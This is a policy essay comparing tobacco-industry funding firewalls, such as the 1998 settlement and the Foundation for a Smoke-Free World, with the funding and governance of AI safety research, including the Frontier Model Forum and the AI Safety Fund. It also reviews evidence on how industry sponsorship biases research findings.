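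The settlement was strictest about the research council, which the companies may not recreate "in any form". The Tobacco Institute also had to close, as did the Center for Indoor Air Research, which the companies had set up in the 1980s when second-hand smoke became a political issue. But the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement* notes that the companies could form new versions of these two under the settlement's rules. Kessler's order later limited their ability to do so. *A Complex Achievement* (2020), a study of the settlement, says that both the council and the centre had played a central part in the fraud, so it is odd that the states permanently banned only one of them.

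The companies could also form new trade associations. Each had to promise in writing not to act against the settlement, and to adopt by-laws on staff, lawyers and records:

- The board appoints the officers, who must be the association's own employees and may not work for a member company or sit on its board.
- The association's lawyers must be independent, and nobody at their firm may represent a member company at the same time.
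- The association must keep minutes that describe the substance of its board meetings.

The rule on lawyers was a sensible response to the special projects. But the by-laws allow company executives to sit on the association's board. A cigarette company's chief executive cannot run the association, but can help choose the person who does and set that person's pay. The rules do more to prevent one person from holding both jobs than to separate the staff's interests from the members'.

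The 1998 agreement let state officials inspect a new association's records and interview its staff, but only if they had reasonable cause to suspect a violation and gave at least ten business days' notice. They could not see documents covered by legal privilege, which was a large exception in an industry whose lawyers had managed research. The agreement also preserved the companies' existing claims of privilege over the dissolved bodies' papers. The beef programme's accountants, by contrast, can check time sheets without first suspecting a particular offence.

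The rules last for very different lengths of time.

| Rule in the 1998 settlement | How long it applies |
|---|---|
| The companies may not recreate the research council | No end date |
| New trade associations must have separate officers and lawyers | No end date |
| New trade associations must keep board minutes | At least five years after writing them |
| States may inspect a new association | Seven years after its founding |
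| States may inspect a company's own records | Seven years after the settlement became final in the state |
| The largest companies must keep internal documents online | Until 30 June 2010 |

For an association founded in 1999, these inspections would have ended in 2006, while its duty to keep separate officers and lawyers continued. States could still use their ordinary legal powers, but a firewall relies more on the members' honesty once inspections end. The companies' online documents have remained available for longer. Kessler extended the companies' duty to publish them until September 2016, and the University of California, San Francisco built a permanent public library from them, so researchers can still read the letters in which the companies discussed how to use their scientists.

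The settlement also restricts the companies' lobbying. They may not oppose certain state and local measures against youth smoking, or support laws that would reduce the states' rights under the settlement. Their lobbyists must certify in writing that they will not take positions on legislation for a company without its express authorisation, which makes it harder for the company to disown those positions later.

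These limits are narrow. The companies remain free to fight tobacco taxes, to challenge youth smoking laws in court, and to oppose any bill that combines a protected measure with something else. For example, they could oppose a bill that both limited cigarette vending machines and raised taxes.

Another clause of the settlement forbids the companies from agreeing among themselves to suppress research into smoking and health. It doesn't require any company to do research, or to publish what it considers privileged. In 2000 Philip Morris started its own external research programme, which critics soon compared with the Center for Indoor Air Research because some of the same people were involved. A court ruled in 2004 that the settlement did not by itself remove the likelihood of future violations, according to the Justice Department's summary of the racketeering case.

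### Industry money that the industry did not control

The settlement also created a foundation to reduce youth smoking, fund studies and educate the public about tobacco. The cigarette companies paid for it but had no part in running it. Associations of state attorneys general, governors and legislators each chose two directors, and those six chose another five. The companies owed $1.7 billion before adjustments: $25 million a year for ten years, plus $250 million for public education in 1999 and $300 million in each of the next four years. Unlike a sponsor of the Health Effects Institute, a company that disliked an advertisement or a study could not simply cancel its next payment.

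In return, the foundation accepted limits that protected the companies. It may not use any of its money, including money from other sources, to lobby, support candidates or take sides in referendums. It could use the public education money only for advertising and education on the addictiveness, health effects and social costs of tobacco, and not for a "personal attack on, or vilification of" any person, company or government agency. The settlement did not define "personal attack" or "vilification".

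The American Legacy Foundation is now called Truth Initiative, according to the foundation's *Master Settlement Agreement*. Its advertising campaign, "truth", told teenagers how cigarette companies behaved. In a 2001 radio advertisement, a man who said he was a dog walker telephoned Lorillard and offered to sell it dog urine, since cigarettes contain urea. Lorillard said that this and other advertisements broke the ban on vilification, and it threatened to sue.

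The foundation sued first, in Delaware in 2002, asking for a ruling that it had kept to the terms. The judges had to rely on the ordinary meaning of "vilification" and "personal attack". A trial court decided in 2005 that the advertisements were neither, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed in July 2006. The decision left the foundation considerable freedom to criticize the companies harshly, provided it stayed close to the facts.

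The dispute lasted more than four years, and a foundation with less money might have withdrawn the campaign. Lorillard could not use its payments to discipline the foundation, but the clause's vague wording gave it another way to apply pressure. A better clause would have banned false statements about a company, which a court can test, without restricting tone.

The advertisements were probably worth defending. In 2005 Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated that the campaign accounted for about 22 per cent of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002. Some of these researchers worked for the foundation, and the campaign's effect is hard to separate from that of higher prices and other influences. Still, it would be difficult to argue that industry money made the campaign timid.

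The firewall protected the foundation's independence but did not guarantee its income. After 2003, the companies owed it another $300 million for public education only in years when those that had joined the settlement held at least 99.05 per cent of the cigarette market. Smaller competitors kept their share below that level, so the large payments stopped and the foundation had to rely mainly on its savings.

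### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

The American rulings did not cover Philip Morris International (PMI), which sells Marlboro outside the United States and separated from the American Philip Morris in 2008. PMI was therefore free to found a new scientific organisation, and in 2017 it launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. According to *Heated tobacco products*, it pledged $80 million a year for 12 years, or $960 million in total. The foundation's first president was Derek Yach, who had earlier worked on tobacco control at the World Health Organization (WHO).

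The foundation had its own board and described itself as independent. Its 2018 pledge agreement with PMI called it "free from influence" by the company. But the agreement made the money conditional on research into tobacco harm reduction, which means moving smokers to less harmful products such as e-cigarettes and heated tobacco. PMI sells such products. The foundation could choose its grantees without asking PMI and still spend the money on the subject that suited PMI best. *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire* adds that the president appointed the board members, who received $50,000 a year.

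In 2020 the parties revised the agreement to describe the foundation as "free from improper influence" and to let it exchange information with its donor to advance its purpose. Previously, an outsider who found any influence by PMI could say that the foundation had broken its promise, but now someone would have to decide whether the influence was improper, and no outside body had that job. The revision also reportedly cut the later annual payments to less than half of the original amount, so the long pledge had not given the foundation a secure income.

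Health bodies rejected the foundation without waiting for evidence of interference. WHO did so in 2017, and in January 2018 the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada said they would not work with it because they regarded its money as tobacco money. When the foundation asked WHO to reconsider in 2019, 120 organisations and 182 individuals urged WHO to refuse. *Public health round-up* reports that WHO's director-general refused and recommended that governments do the same. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* attributes the rejection entirely to the foundation's funding and its position as an industry proxy, not to its arguments about particular policies.

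Such a boycott could lead scientists to ignore good research paid for by the foundation, including research that could save lives if e-cigarettes help smokers quit. Yach argued that people should not shun sound research because of who funded it. But readers usually cannot repeat a study themselves, so they have to trust the people who chose the question and the method, and a contract clause was unlikely to earn that trust for an industry with this history.

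In 2019, a University of Bath group reported in *The Lancet* that the foundation's tax return for 2018 showed spending of about $7.6 million on communications and about $6.5 million on research grants. These figures suggest that the foundation's reputation was a high priority from the start, but one year's spending doesn't prove that publicity was its real purpose, because a new organisation needs time to award grants.

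Legg, Clift and Gilmore, members of the same group, collected more than 700 items by or about the foundation between September 2017 and September 2021. Their 2023 paper, *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, compared the items with a list of methods that various industries had used to influence science. It found examples of all seven kinds of "safe" research on the list, including studies that treated smoking as a matter of individual choice and studies that presented industry products as the solution. Some reviews did not disclose that tobacco companies had funded work they cited. The journal *Drugs and Alcohol Today* published nine papers by the foundation's staff or grantees in a special issue. Both the journal's editor-in-chief and the guest editor had financial links to the foundation. The publisher later attached an expression of concern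 to all nine papers.

Legg and colleagues also found more than $1.3 million in paid or approved funding for two media outlets that promoted industry-friendly research. A large grantee had launched further organisations whose websites mentioned neither the foundation nor PMI. A legislator who received evidence from one of these organisations would have had to trace its funding through three sets of accounts to connect it to a cigarette company.

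The study has limits. The researchers measured the foundation against a framework that two of them helped develop, and did not compare it with harm reduction research that had no industry money. Their department also receives funding from Bloomberg Philanthropies, which campaigns against tobacco. They relied mainly on public documents and do not claim that the foundation intended to help PMI. But intent matters less than the undisclosed links, which anyone can check, because the special issue had a conflict of interest whether or not the editors meant to favour the authors.

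The foundation has compared itself with organisations that receive legally binding payments from tobacco companies, but Legg and colleagues call this misleading. The foundation created in 1998 was also funded by cigarette money, so comparing the two foundations helps to show which arrangements made the difference.

| | Foundation created by the 1998 settlement | Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, 2017 to 2023 |
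|---|---|---|
| Who set its purpose? | The states, in a settlement with the companies | PMI and the foundation, in a pledge agreement |
| Who chose the board? | State officials' associations, then the directors they had chosen | The foundation's president |
| Could the funder reduce its payments? | Only as the settlement allowed | Yes, by renegotiating the pledge |
| Could it try to influence policy? | No lobbying or election activity | It submitted evidence to governments on tobacco rules |

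In October 2023 the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World announced that it had ended its pledge agreement with PMI after a final payment of $122.5 million and would take no more money from the tobacco industry. It had a new president by then, and in 2024 it renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. The break was an improvement because PMI could no longer withhold a payment. But the organisation still had PMI's money to spend, and its work still centred on harm reduction. People who know it only by its new name may not know where the money came from.

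### Where the comparison with AI is disputed

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares how large technology companies fund academic research with the tobacco industry's methods. Critics of AI companies often make similar comparisons, which are well supported when they concern agenda-setting. A funder in any industry can influence which questions researchers study, and most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also described agenda-setting.

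The comparison is weaker on deception. Cigarette companies publicly denied a danger that their own documents acknowledged, while the heads of several AI companies publicly warn about their products and ask for regulation. Bias is still possible, since a company might stress distant dangers to draw attention away from present ones, or support rules that its smaller rivals can't afford. But this would be a different kind of bias from the one Kessler described, and critics would need evidence of it from the AI industry itself.

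People also disagree about whether the interests of AI companies conflict with the public's as deeply as those of tobacco companies do. WHO's tobacco treaty rests on the view that the conflict between the industry and public health is "irreconcilable", which is why many health experts want cigarette companies to have no role in research or policy. A cigarette harms people when they use it as intended, whereas an AI company could plausibly make more money by selling a safer model. The nuclear utilities, which feared each other's accidents, may be a closer parallel in that respect. However, an AI company that is racing its competitors may decide that it can't delay a release for safety tests, even when every company would be better off if they all waited.

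Refusing industry money, the remedy that worked best against tobacco, would also be harder in AI safety research. Health researchers could study smokers, death records and cigarettes bought in a shop without the cigarette companies' help, so they could refuse the companies' money. A researcher who wants to test an unreleased AI model has to get it from the company that made it.

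## Whether industry funding changes research findings

The cigarette companies' internal documents show that lawyers chose scientists for the answers they were likely to give. Few other industries have had to hand over such documents, so researchers usually have to look for a funder's influence by collecting studies of similar products, sorting them by who paid, and comparing the results.

If sponsored studies favor their sponsors more than other studies do, there is a problem for a firewall to prevent, but its designers also need to know what causes the difference.

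### Company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. Reports of clinical trials usually name their funder, and many trials are similar enough to compare, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed this evidence for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. They found 75 papers, covering more than 8,000 trials, that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

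The reviewers pooled the results as risk ratios. A risk ratio is the share of sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
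| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 out of 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored trials did. This is a real difference, though about 36 of the sponsored trials would still not find that the drug worked. The reviewers rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The figure for harms is too uncertain to be useful.

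Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored trials were better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. A journal reviewer using a standard checklist would therefore have had no reason to rate them lower. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, said there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases" (University of Sydney, 2017). According to Medical Xpress (2017), the review team thought sponsors could influence how a study framed its question, was designed, analysed its data, selected results to report or presented its conclusions in a favourable light.

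### Why a difference does not prove interference

Companies and public bodies don't fund the same trials, and that alone could produce a difference in results through what statisticians call confounding. Besides who paid, the two groups of trials may differ in something else that affects the results, such as how promising the drugs were to begin with.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 70 per cent of trials of promising drugs succeed, compared with 30 per cent of trials of less promising drugs, regardless of who funds them. Companies and public funders each sponsor 100 trials, but the companies prefer promising drugs.

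| | Company-sponsored | Publicly funded |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of promising drugs | 70 | 40 |
| Trials of long shots | 30 | 60 |
| Successes among promising drugs | 49 | 28 |
| Successes among long shots | 9 | 18 |
| All successes | 58 | 46 |

The risk ratio is 58 divided by 46, or 1.26. This is almost exactly what the Cochrane reviewers found, even though no company in the example influenced any researcher. Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but this type of comparison can't support a claim that strong.

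A promising drug should produce good results, but that gives researchers no reason to overstate them, so the mismatch between results and conclusions is harder to explain this way. However, only six papers examined the mismatch, and the top of the confidence interval is close to no difference.

The difference can also be harmful when nobody interfered. Suppose a company tests its new painkiller against a placebo, when doctors want to know whether it works better than a cheap existing one. The trial may be flawless and its result correct, but patients still don't learn what they need to know. The statistics don't distinguish this trial from one that succeeded because the drug was promising.

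### Reviews of passive smoking

People who review existing studies don't choose which drug to test, so comparing reviews avoids part of this problem. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who had written it. Barnes and Bero then classified authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have taken its money or joined activities it sponsored.

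Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and authors affiliated with the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those. The researchers controlled for quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, and only affiliation predicted the conclusion. The odds ratio for affiliation was 88.4 (confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

An odds ratio that large is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that a review by affiliated authors was "88 times more likely" to find no harm, but 88.4 is the ratio of the odds. Suppose that 10 out of 100 unaffiliated reviews find no harm, so the odds are 10 to 90. Multiplying by 88.4 gives odds of almost 10 to 1, or about 91 out of 100 affiliated reviews, which makes them about nine times as likely to find no harm. Even at the bottom of the confidence interval, 65 out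 of 100 affiliated reviews would find no harm.

This effect is far larger than in drug trials, and differences in the product can't explain it because all the reviewers were writing about tobacco smoke. But the figures don't show whether the money changed anyone's mind. The industry may have chosen scientists who already doubted the danger, as its lawyers did with their special projects. A ban on pressuring researchers would stop funders from changing researchers' minds that way, but not from choosing researchers who already agree with them. To prevent that, someone other than the funder has to choose the researchers.

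Reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and weight show a similar pattern, though the numbers are very small. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* reports favourable results in three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsors. Again, the standard quality ratings barely differed between the two groups.

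### Sound studies of convenient questions

A funder can mislead people without paying for a single bad study. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe two ways this can happen. In one, "industrial selection", a company funds scientists whose methods or views already suit it and doesn't interfere with their work. In their example, companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. The money helped these scientists become prominent, so their methods spread.

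The other way is "industrial distraction", in which a company pays for research on another cause of the harm. Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity. Exercise matters, and the studies may be excellent, but they draw attention away from sugar.

These are individual cases, so they don't show how common the practice is. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) provides statistical evidence from one field that papers by researchers with industry ties were less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features. A study of whether users can learn to spot false posts, for instance, is less threatening to a platform than a study of whether its recommendation system spreads them. Confounding is possible here too, because researchers who like studying individual users may be more willing to work with companies.

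### When the company also holds the data

A drug company usually has to run a trial to find out whether its product harms people, whereas a social media company collects that information every day. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that this gives technology companies unusual control, because they may learn of a harm first, keep the evidence private, and decide which outsiders can look for it. The companies would keep this control even if a research programme took none of their money.

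Bak-Coleman and colleagues trace how researchers' access to platform data has shrunk. In the mid-2010s most platforms let researchers download large amounts of data, but they restricted this after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' data. Meta later closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to track what was spreading on its platforms. X told some researchers to delete the data they had or pay $42,000 a month. Researchers who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for data. They had already produced several papers when they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users with known political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that this was deliberate, but outsiders had no other data to check it against.

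A joint project on the 2020 US election shows that research can look independent and still depend on the company it studies. Academics worked with Meta's researchers, the team publicly filed its plans in advance, and an independent observer watched the process. However, Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the observer called the result "independence by permission". During the study period, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content. It may have had good reasons to do this around an election, but the researchers were then measuring a cleaner platform than the one people normally used. Readers and journal reviewers learned about the measures only later, so the reviewers could not take them into account.

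Some of the paper's other criticism is less convincing. One of the election studies found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent. The result was statistically significant until the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Bak-Coleman and colleagues contrast this with a Meta study of the benefits of social networks, which used a looser threshold. But that study dates from 2010, and scientists became much stricter about such corrections between the two studies, so the contrast may reflect a change in statistical practice as much as a double standard.

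They oppose "an absolute firewall between industry and academia" because researchers would lose access to data and companies would lose useful advice. They prefer laws that require companies to share data, secure facilities where independent boards decide who may analyse it, and a duty on companies to disclose at least which experiments they have run. This disclosure would help outsiders notice when a company has run an experiment without publishing the results.

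### What AI companies and universities study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for a similar pattern in AI. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety" and "bias". An OpenAI model then checked the matches, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and sorted these into eight categories. Each institution got credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

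Companies concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. They published much less on what happens once people use the products. The researchers also searched all the generative AI papers for high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' papers touched on any of these.

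The gap of two percentage points is small, which suggests that universities neglect these subjects too. It is wider for some topics. The universities published a little over twice as many generative AI papers as the companies overall, but they published 53 on misinformation to the companies' 8, and 53 on medical settings to the companies' 9. On accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors, the universities published 28 and the companies 24, so the companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to it. This would make commercial sense, because customers complain when a model gives them false information.

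These counts are rough. The search for medical papers used the terms "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss a paper on chatbots' advice to patients that used none of them. The dataset lacks 92 abstracts and anything that appeared only on Meta's website. It also stops in March 2025, and AI research has changed a lot since then. The study covers only what companies published, and they may have investigated misinformation without publishing the work.

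A more basic limit for evaluating firewalls is that Strauss and colleagues compared companies with universities, not industry-funded research with other research. A university paper may have had a company grant and still be counted as academic. They also suggest that companies' interest in testing and alignment comes partly from a philosophy concerned with catastrophic risks, which many researchers held before the companies had products to sell. If that is right, commercial incentives explain only part of the pattern.

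Companies can also influence which questions the field studies without funding anyone else. The five companies' papers had about 120,000 citations, while the six universities' much larger output had 79,000. A non-profit policy manager told Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (*Studying People to Study AI*, 2026) that people tend to trust the companies' evidence because they assume the best scientists work there. The manager called this "very problematic" because the companies have an incentive to make their models seem robust.

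### Disclosure as a remedy

The usual response to concerns about industry funding is to disclose who paid for the research. Disclosure takes little effort and leaves researchers free to accept the money, but papers fairly often omit it. According to the BMJ, three quarters of the passive smoking reviews did not say who had funded them.

Disclosure is also patchy in technology research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* reports that half of the social media research in top journals had disclosable ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment. Most of the researchers did not disclose them. A small group of scientists with long-standing industry relationships had most of the ties, but undisclosed ties were also common among reviewers and editors. Industry-linked research got more attention from policymakers and the press, so legislators were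 more likely to hear about it, though they were unlikely to learn of the ties.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues offer a cruder sign of the same problem. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who received its grants or fellowships, but a search of a large database found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged the company's funding. The gap doesn't measure how many grantees failed to disclose, because it compares people with papers and some grantees may never have published anything from the grant. The authors think most omissions are innocent, because researchers don't believe the ties affected their work.

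In July 2026, Cailin O'Connor, one of Bak-Coleman's co-authors, and Craig Callender published an open letter asking philosophy journals to require authors to disclose relevant industry ties. They explain their reasoning in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (O'Connor and Callender, 2026). The philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) quotes the letter as saying that ties are "now especially common between philosophers and technology companies producing AI products". O'Connor said that connections between industry and philosophy had grown greatly in the past five years, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026). More than 150 people signed the letter in its first week.

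Readers can check a philosopher's argument without knowing who paid for it, but *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026) gives good reasons to disclose funding anyway. Its author is enthusiastic about AI and has taken no industry money. Readers can't tell from the argument why a philosopher chose that question, or why a strong objection got two sentences and a weak one got two pages. A company could also fund only philosophers who sincerely hold views convenient to it. The paper, which replies to a letter calling for disclosure, objects to parts of that letter, such as its call to disclose close friendships with company employees and to apply the rule to papers already in print.

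The author's larger complaint is that the letter singles out industry, when most philosophers who write about AI are critical of it, journals prefer critical papers, and foundations have agendas too. The main example is the Mellon Foundation, a major funder of the humanities that gives priority to social justice. The author is right that any funder can skew a field by choosing whom to support. This is a reason to disclose foundation grants as well, and the disclosure proposed in the letter covers all outside funding. The claim that industry money merely balances a hostile literature is less convincing. As the author concedes, the right amount of criticism depends on how harmful AI is, which nobody can learn by counting papers for and against.

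Many authors already name their grants, but a list of grants omits other ties to a company. An AI researcher may depend on the company for early access to a model, or may have worked there until last year.

Even complete disclosure of funding doesn't tell readers how far to discount a study. The figures from drug trials might suggest a modest discount and those from passive smoking a drastic one. The funder's name also doesn't distinguish a study that the company designed from one that the Health Effects Institute commissioned with carmakers' money. A more useful disclosure would identify who chose the question, who held the data, who analysed it and who could have stopped publication. In 2017 some medical journals asked authors to state the sponsor's role in a study's design, conduct and publication, but Medical Xpress reported that the practice was not widespread. No statement in a published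 paper can tell readers about the studies that a company declined to fund or refused to supply with data.

### Has anyone tested a firewall?

No study appears to compare industry funding behind a firewall with industry funding without one. The studies discussed here make other comparisons, and each covers only some of the six channels through which a funder can influence or exploit research.

| Source | What it compares | Channels it bears on |
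|---|---|---|
| Lundh and colleagues | Company-sponsored and other medical studies | Money, questions, publication |
| Barnes and Bero | Reviews by authors with and without tobacco ties | Money, people |
| *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* | Industry-sponsored and other reviews of sweetened drinks | Money |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Nothing systematically; they argue from cases | Questions, people, access, publication, reputation |
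| Strauss and colleagues | Papers from AI companies and from universities | Questions, access |
| *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* | Papers with and without industry ties | Questions, people, reputation |

The nearest thing to a test is a comparison, in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, of 409 trials that all had some industry money. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and in 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Public bodies may prefer to join trials whose outcome is less certain, which could explain some of the gap. The company may also still have designed a trial that had a second funder, so mixed funding is not a firewall.

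The same researchers also looked at who analysed the data, which is closer to what a firewall might regulate. When only industry employees did the analysis, 93 per cent of results favoured the sponsor, compared with 87 per cent otherwise. The odds ratio was 1.8, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 3.9, so using outside analysts may make a large difference or none.

A proper test would randomly assign projects to a firewalled fund or to the companies' own research offices and compare the findings. Random assignment would deal with confounding, but the test would need many projects. Suppose that half of independent studies favour the industry and that company funding raises this to about 64 per cent, as the Cochrane ratio implies. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a firewall that removed the whole difference, researchers would need roughly 210 studies per group. If the firewall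 removed only half of the difference, they would need about 820 per group. A safety fund that makes a few dozen grants would fall far short of either number.

Researchers could treat Britain's gambling levy as a natural experiment by comparing studies from before and after April 2025. However, the levy changed both the size of the budget and who chose the research, so the two effects would be hard to separate.

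A small fund can still keep records that outsiders could check without much statistics. It could list the proposals it rejected and who rejected them, the dates when each company granted or refused access to a model, and how long each finished report waited for publication. If a company kept refusing access to people who wanted to study its models' failures, records from a few dozen grants might be enough to reveal it.

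## How jointly funded AI safety programmes are separated from lobbying

The AI Safety Fund, which has made 23 grants in two rounds, is small enough to keep records of that kind. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the 11 recipients in the second round, chosen from more than 100 proposals, but not the people who chose them.

When the fund began in 2023, an outside non-profit ran it, a design that partly resembled the Health Effects Institute's. Since 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own association, has run it directly, so the funders' representatives now oversee the grants.

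### The Forum's rules for itself

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum writes guidance on testing and safeguards, supports research, and helps its members warn each other about threats.

Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum. The 2024 terms in its *Membership* require each company to provide at least three years of financial support but give no amounts. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports operating revenue of $2 million in the first year and $3 million in the second. If the six members paid equal fees and nobody else contributed, each paid about $500,000 in the second year, and the Forum would lose a sixth of its income if one left. The three-year commitment should discourage a company from leaving over a report it dislikes, though the terms mention no penalty for doing so.

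The 2024 terms also required each member to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety, whereas cigarette companies in the 1960s publicly denied that smoking was harmful. Each member also had to show that its internal safety reviews could delay or suspend a release.

The Forum promises that it "does not engage in lobbying" but does not define the term. If it means lobbying in the tax sense, the promise does not cover most dealings with government agencies. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists four submissions to the US government between September 2024 and September 2025. Three dealt with technical guidance on testing AI models and preventing their misuse. The fourth responded to a request for ideas for the AI Action Plan, a broad statement of federal policy.

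All four comments were advocacy, since the Forum's staff wrote them to influence policy, but none was about a bill. Such comments can be useful, because officials can't write good guidance on testing frontier models without hearing from people who test them. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, also talks to the industry's regulator, but its rule against promotion covers publicity as well as legislation. The Forum's public description of its governance contains no comparable rule, so the Forum's promise would not stop it from advertising how responsible its members are.

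The Forum's board brings it closer to its members' political work. The annual report lists six directors, one from each company, and four of them have jobs in policy or public affairs:

- Anthropic's director is its head of global affairs.
- Google DeepMind's is its head of frontier policy and public affairs.
- Meta's is its director of AI policy and governance.
- OpenAI's is its head of national security policy.

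Microsoft sent its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon sent a director from its cloud business. None of the six directors has a research title. Companies usually rely on their policy staff to decide what they want from government, though a policy job doesn't necessarily involve lobbying and may include writing the company's internal safety rules. At INPO, utility chief executives sit on the boards of both the inspection body and the lobbying body. The Forum's member companies have gone further by putting policy staff in charge of the safety body. A promise that the Forum won't lobby doesn't restrict what these directors do in their main jobs.

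There are sensible reasons for choosing heads of policy, since they can commit their company to a common standard, which researchers usually can't, and engineers can still do the technical work. The Frontier Model Forum's recent guidance on jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, seems to have come about this way. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains how to score a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how wide a range of tasks it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Three of the five company officials who praised the framework in the announcement work in policy or public affairs, and one of those three thanked the security experts at member companies who developed it.

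Even so, the scale could become politically important. If a legislature required companies to report serious jailbreaks, it would need a definition of "serious", and the Forum's scale would be an obvious choice. The companies would then have written the test for what they must report. Outsiders can comment on the framework until 21 December 2026, after which the Forum will review their suggestions "in consultation with our members".

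The companies' agreement to share information raises a similar problem. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers, and dangerous capabilities. The annual report doesn't explain which employees may see these warnings. If policy staff can, they may learn that a rival's model helps people make weapons well before any legislator does. A rule that kept the warnings among security and safety staff would burden the companies very little.

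In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory board to help guide its strategy, and in 2024 it said the board would be global and include people from universities and civil society. The Forum no longer mentions the advisory board when describing its governance, and its annual report doesn't list any members. It may still consult outsiders informally. Like the Forum, INPO keeps outsiders off its own board, but it has a standing council of them.

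### The AI Safety Fund under Meridian

The fund was better protected from lobbying than the Forum because it had an independent administrator. Four companies and four philanthropic donors put up the first $10 million or so, and the Meridian Institute, a non-profit founded in 1997 to help organisations work together on public problems, agreed to run the grant process.

Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* describes an advisory committee of independent experts, people with grantmaking experience, and "experts from AI companies" that would support Meridian. The AI companies thus kept at least an advisory role, whereas the Health Effects Institute doesn't let its sponsors take part in selecting studies. The announcement set no limit on the companies' share of the seats and no rule for proposals about their own products.

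Meridian was also on friendly terms with the Forum. In *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), Meridian Institute said it would draw on the member companies' expertise, and left future announcements to the Forum. This was not improper, since an administrator needs expert advice and the companies had much of the expertise. But an organisation that calls its client a partner may hesitate to displease it.

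The fund also helped the Forum show that a voluntary promise was working. Its members had promised at the White House in 2023 to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in AI systems, and the Forum called the fund "an important part of fulfilling this commitment". That could help a lobbyist argue against compulsory requirements.

Meridian announced the first grants in April 2024. According to the annual report, 12 recipients got a total of $4 million for work on subjects such as biological risks and deceptive behaviour by AI models. There was no open competition. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* says the fund "solicited" the recipients, but doesn't explain who drew up the list. Inviting recipients gets money out quickly, but outsiders cannot compare them with the researchers who were passed over.

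The fund would pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed, so researchers could not use a grant to test a model before its release, when a bad result might still delay the release. But they could often use a deployed model through the same paid service as any other customer. If the fund had allowed work on unreleased models, the companies could have stopped a project by refusing access.

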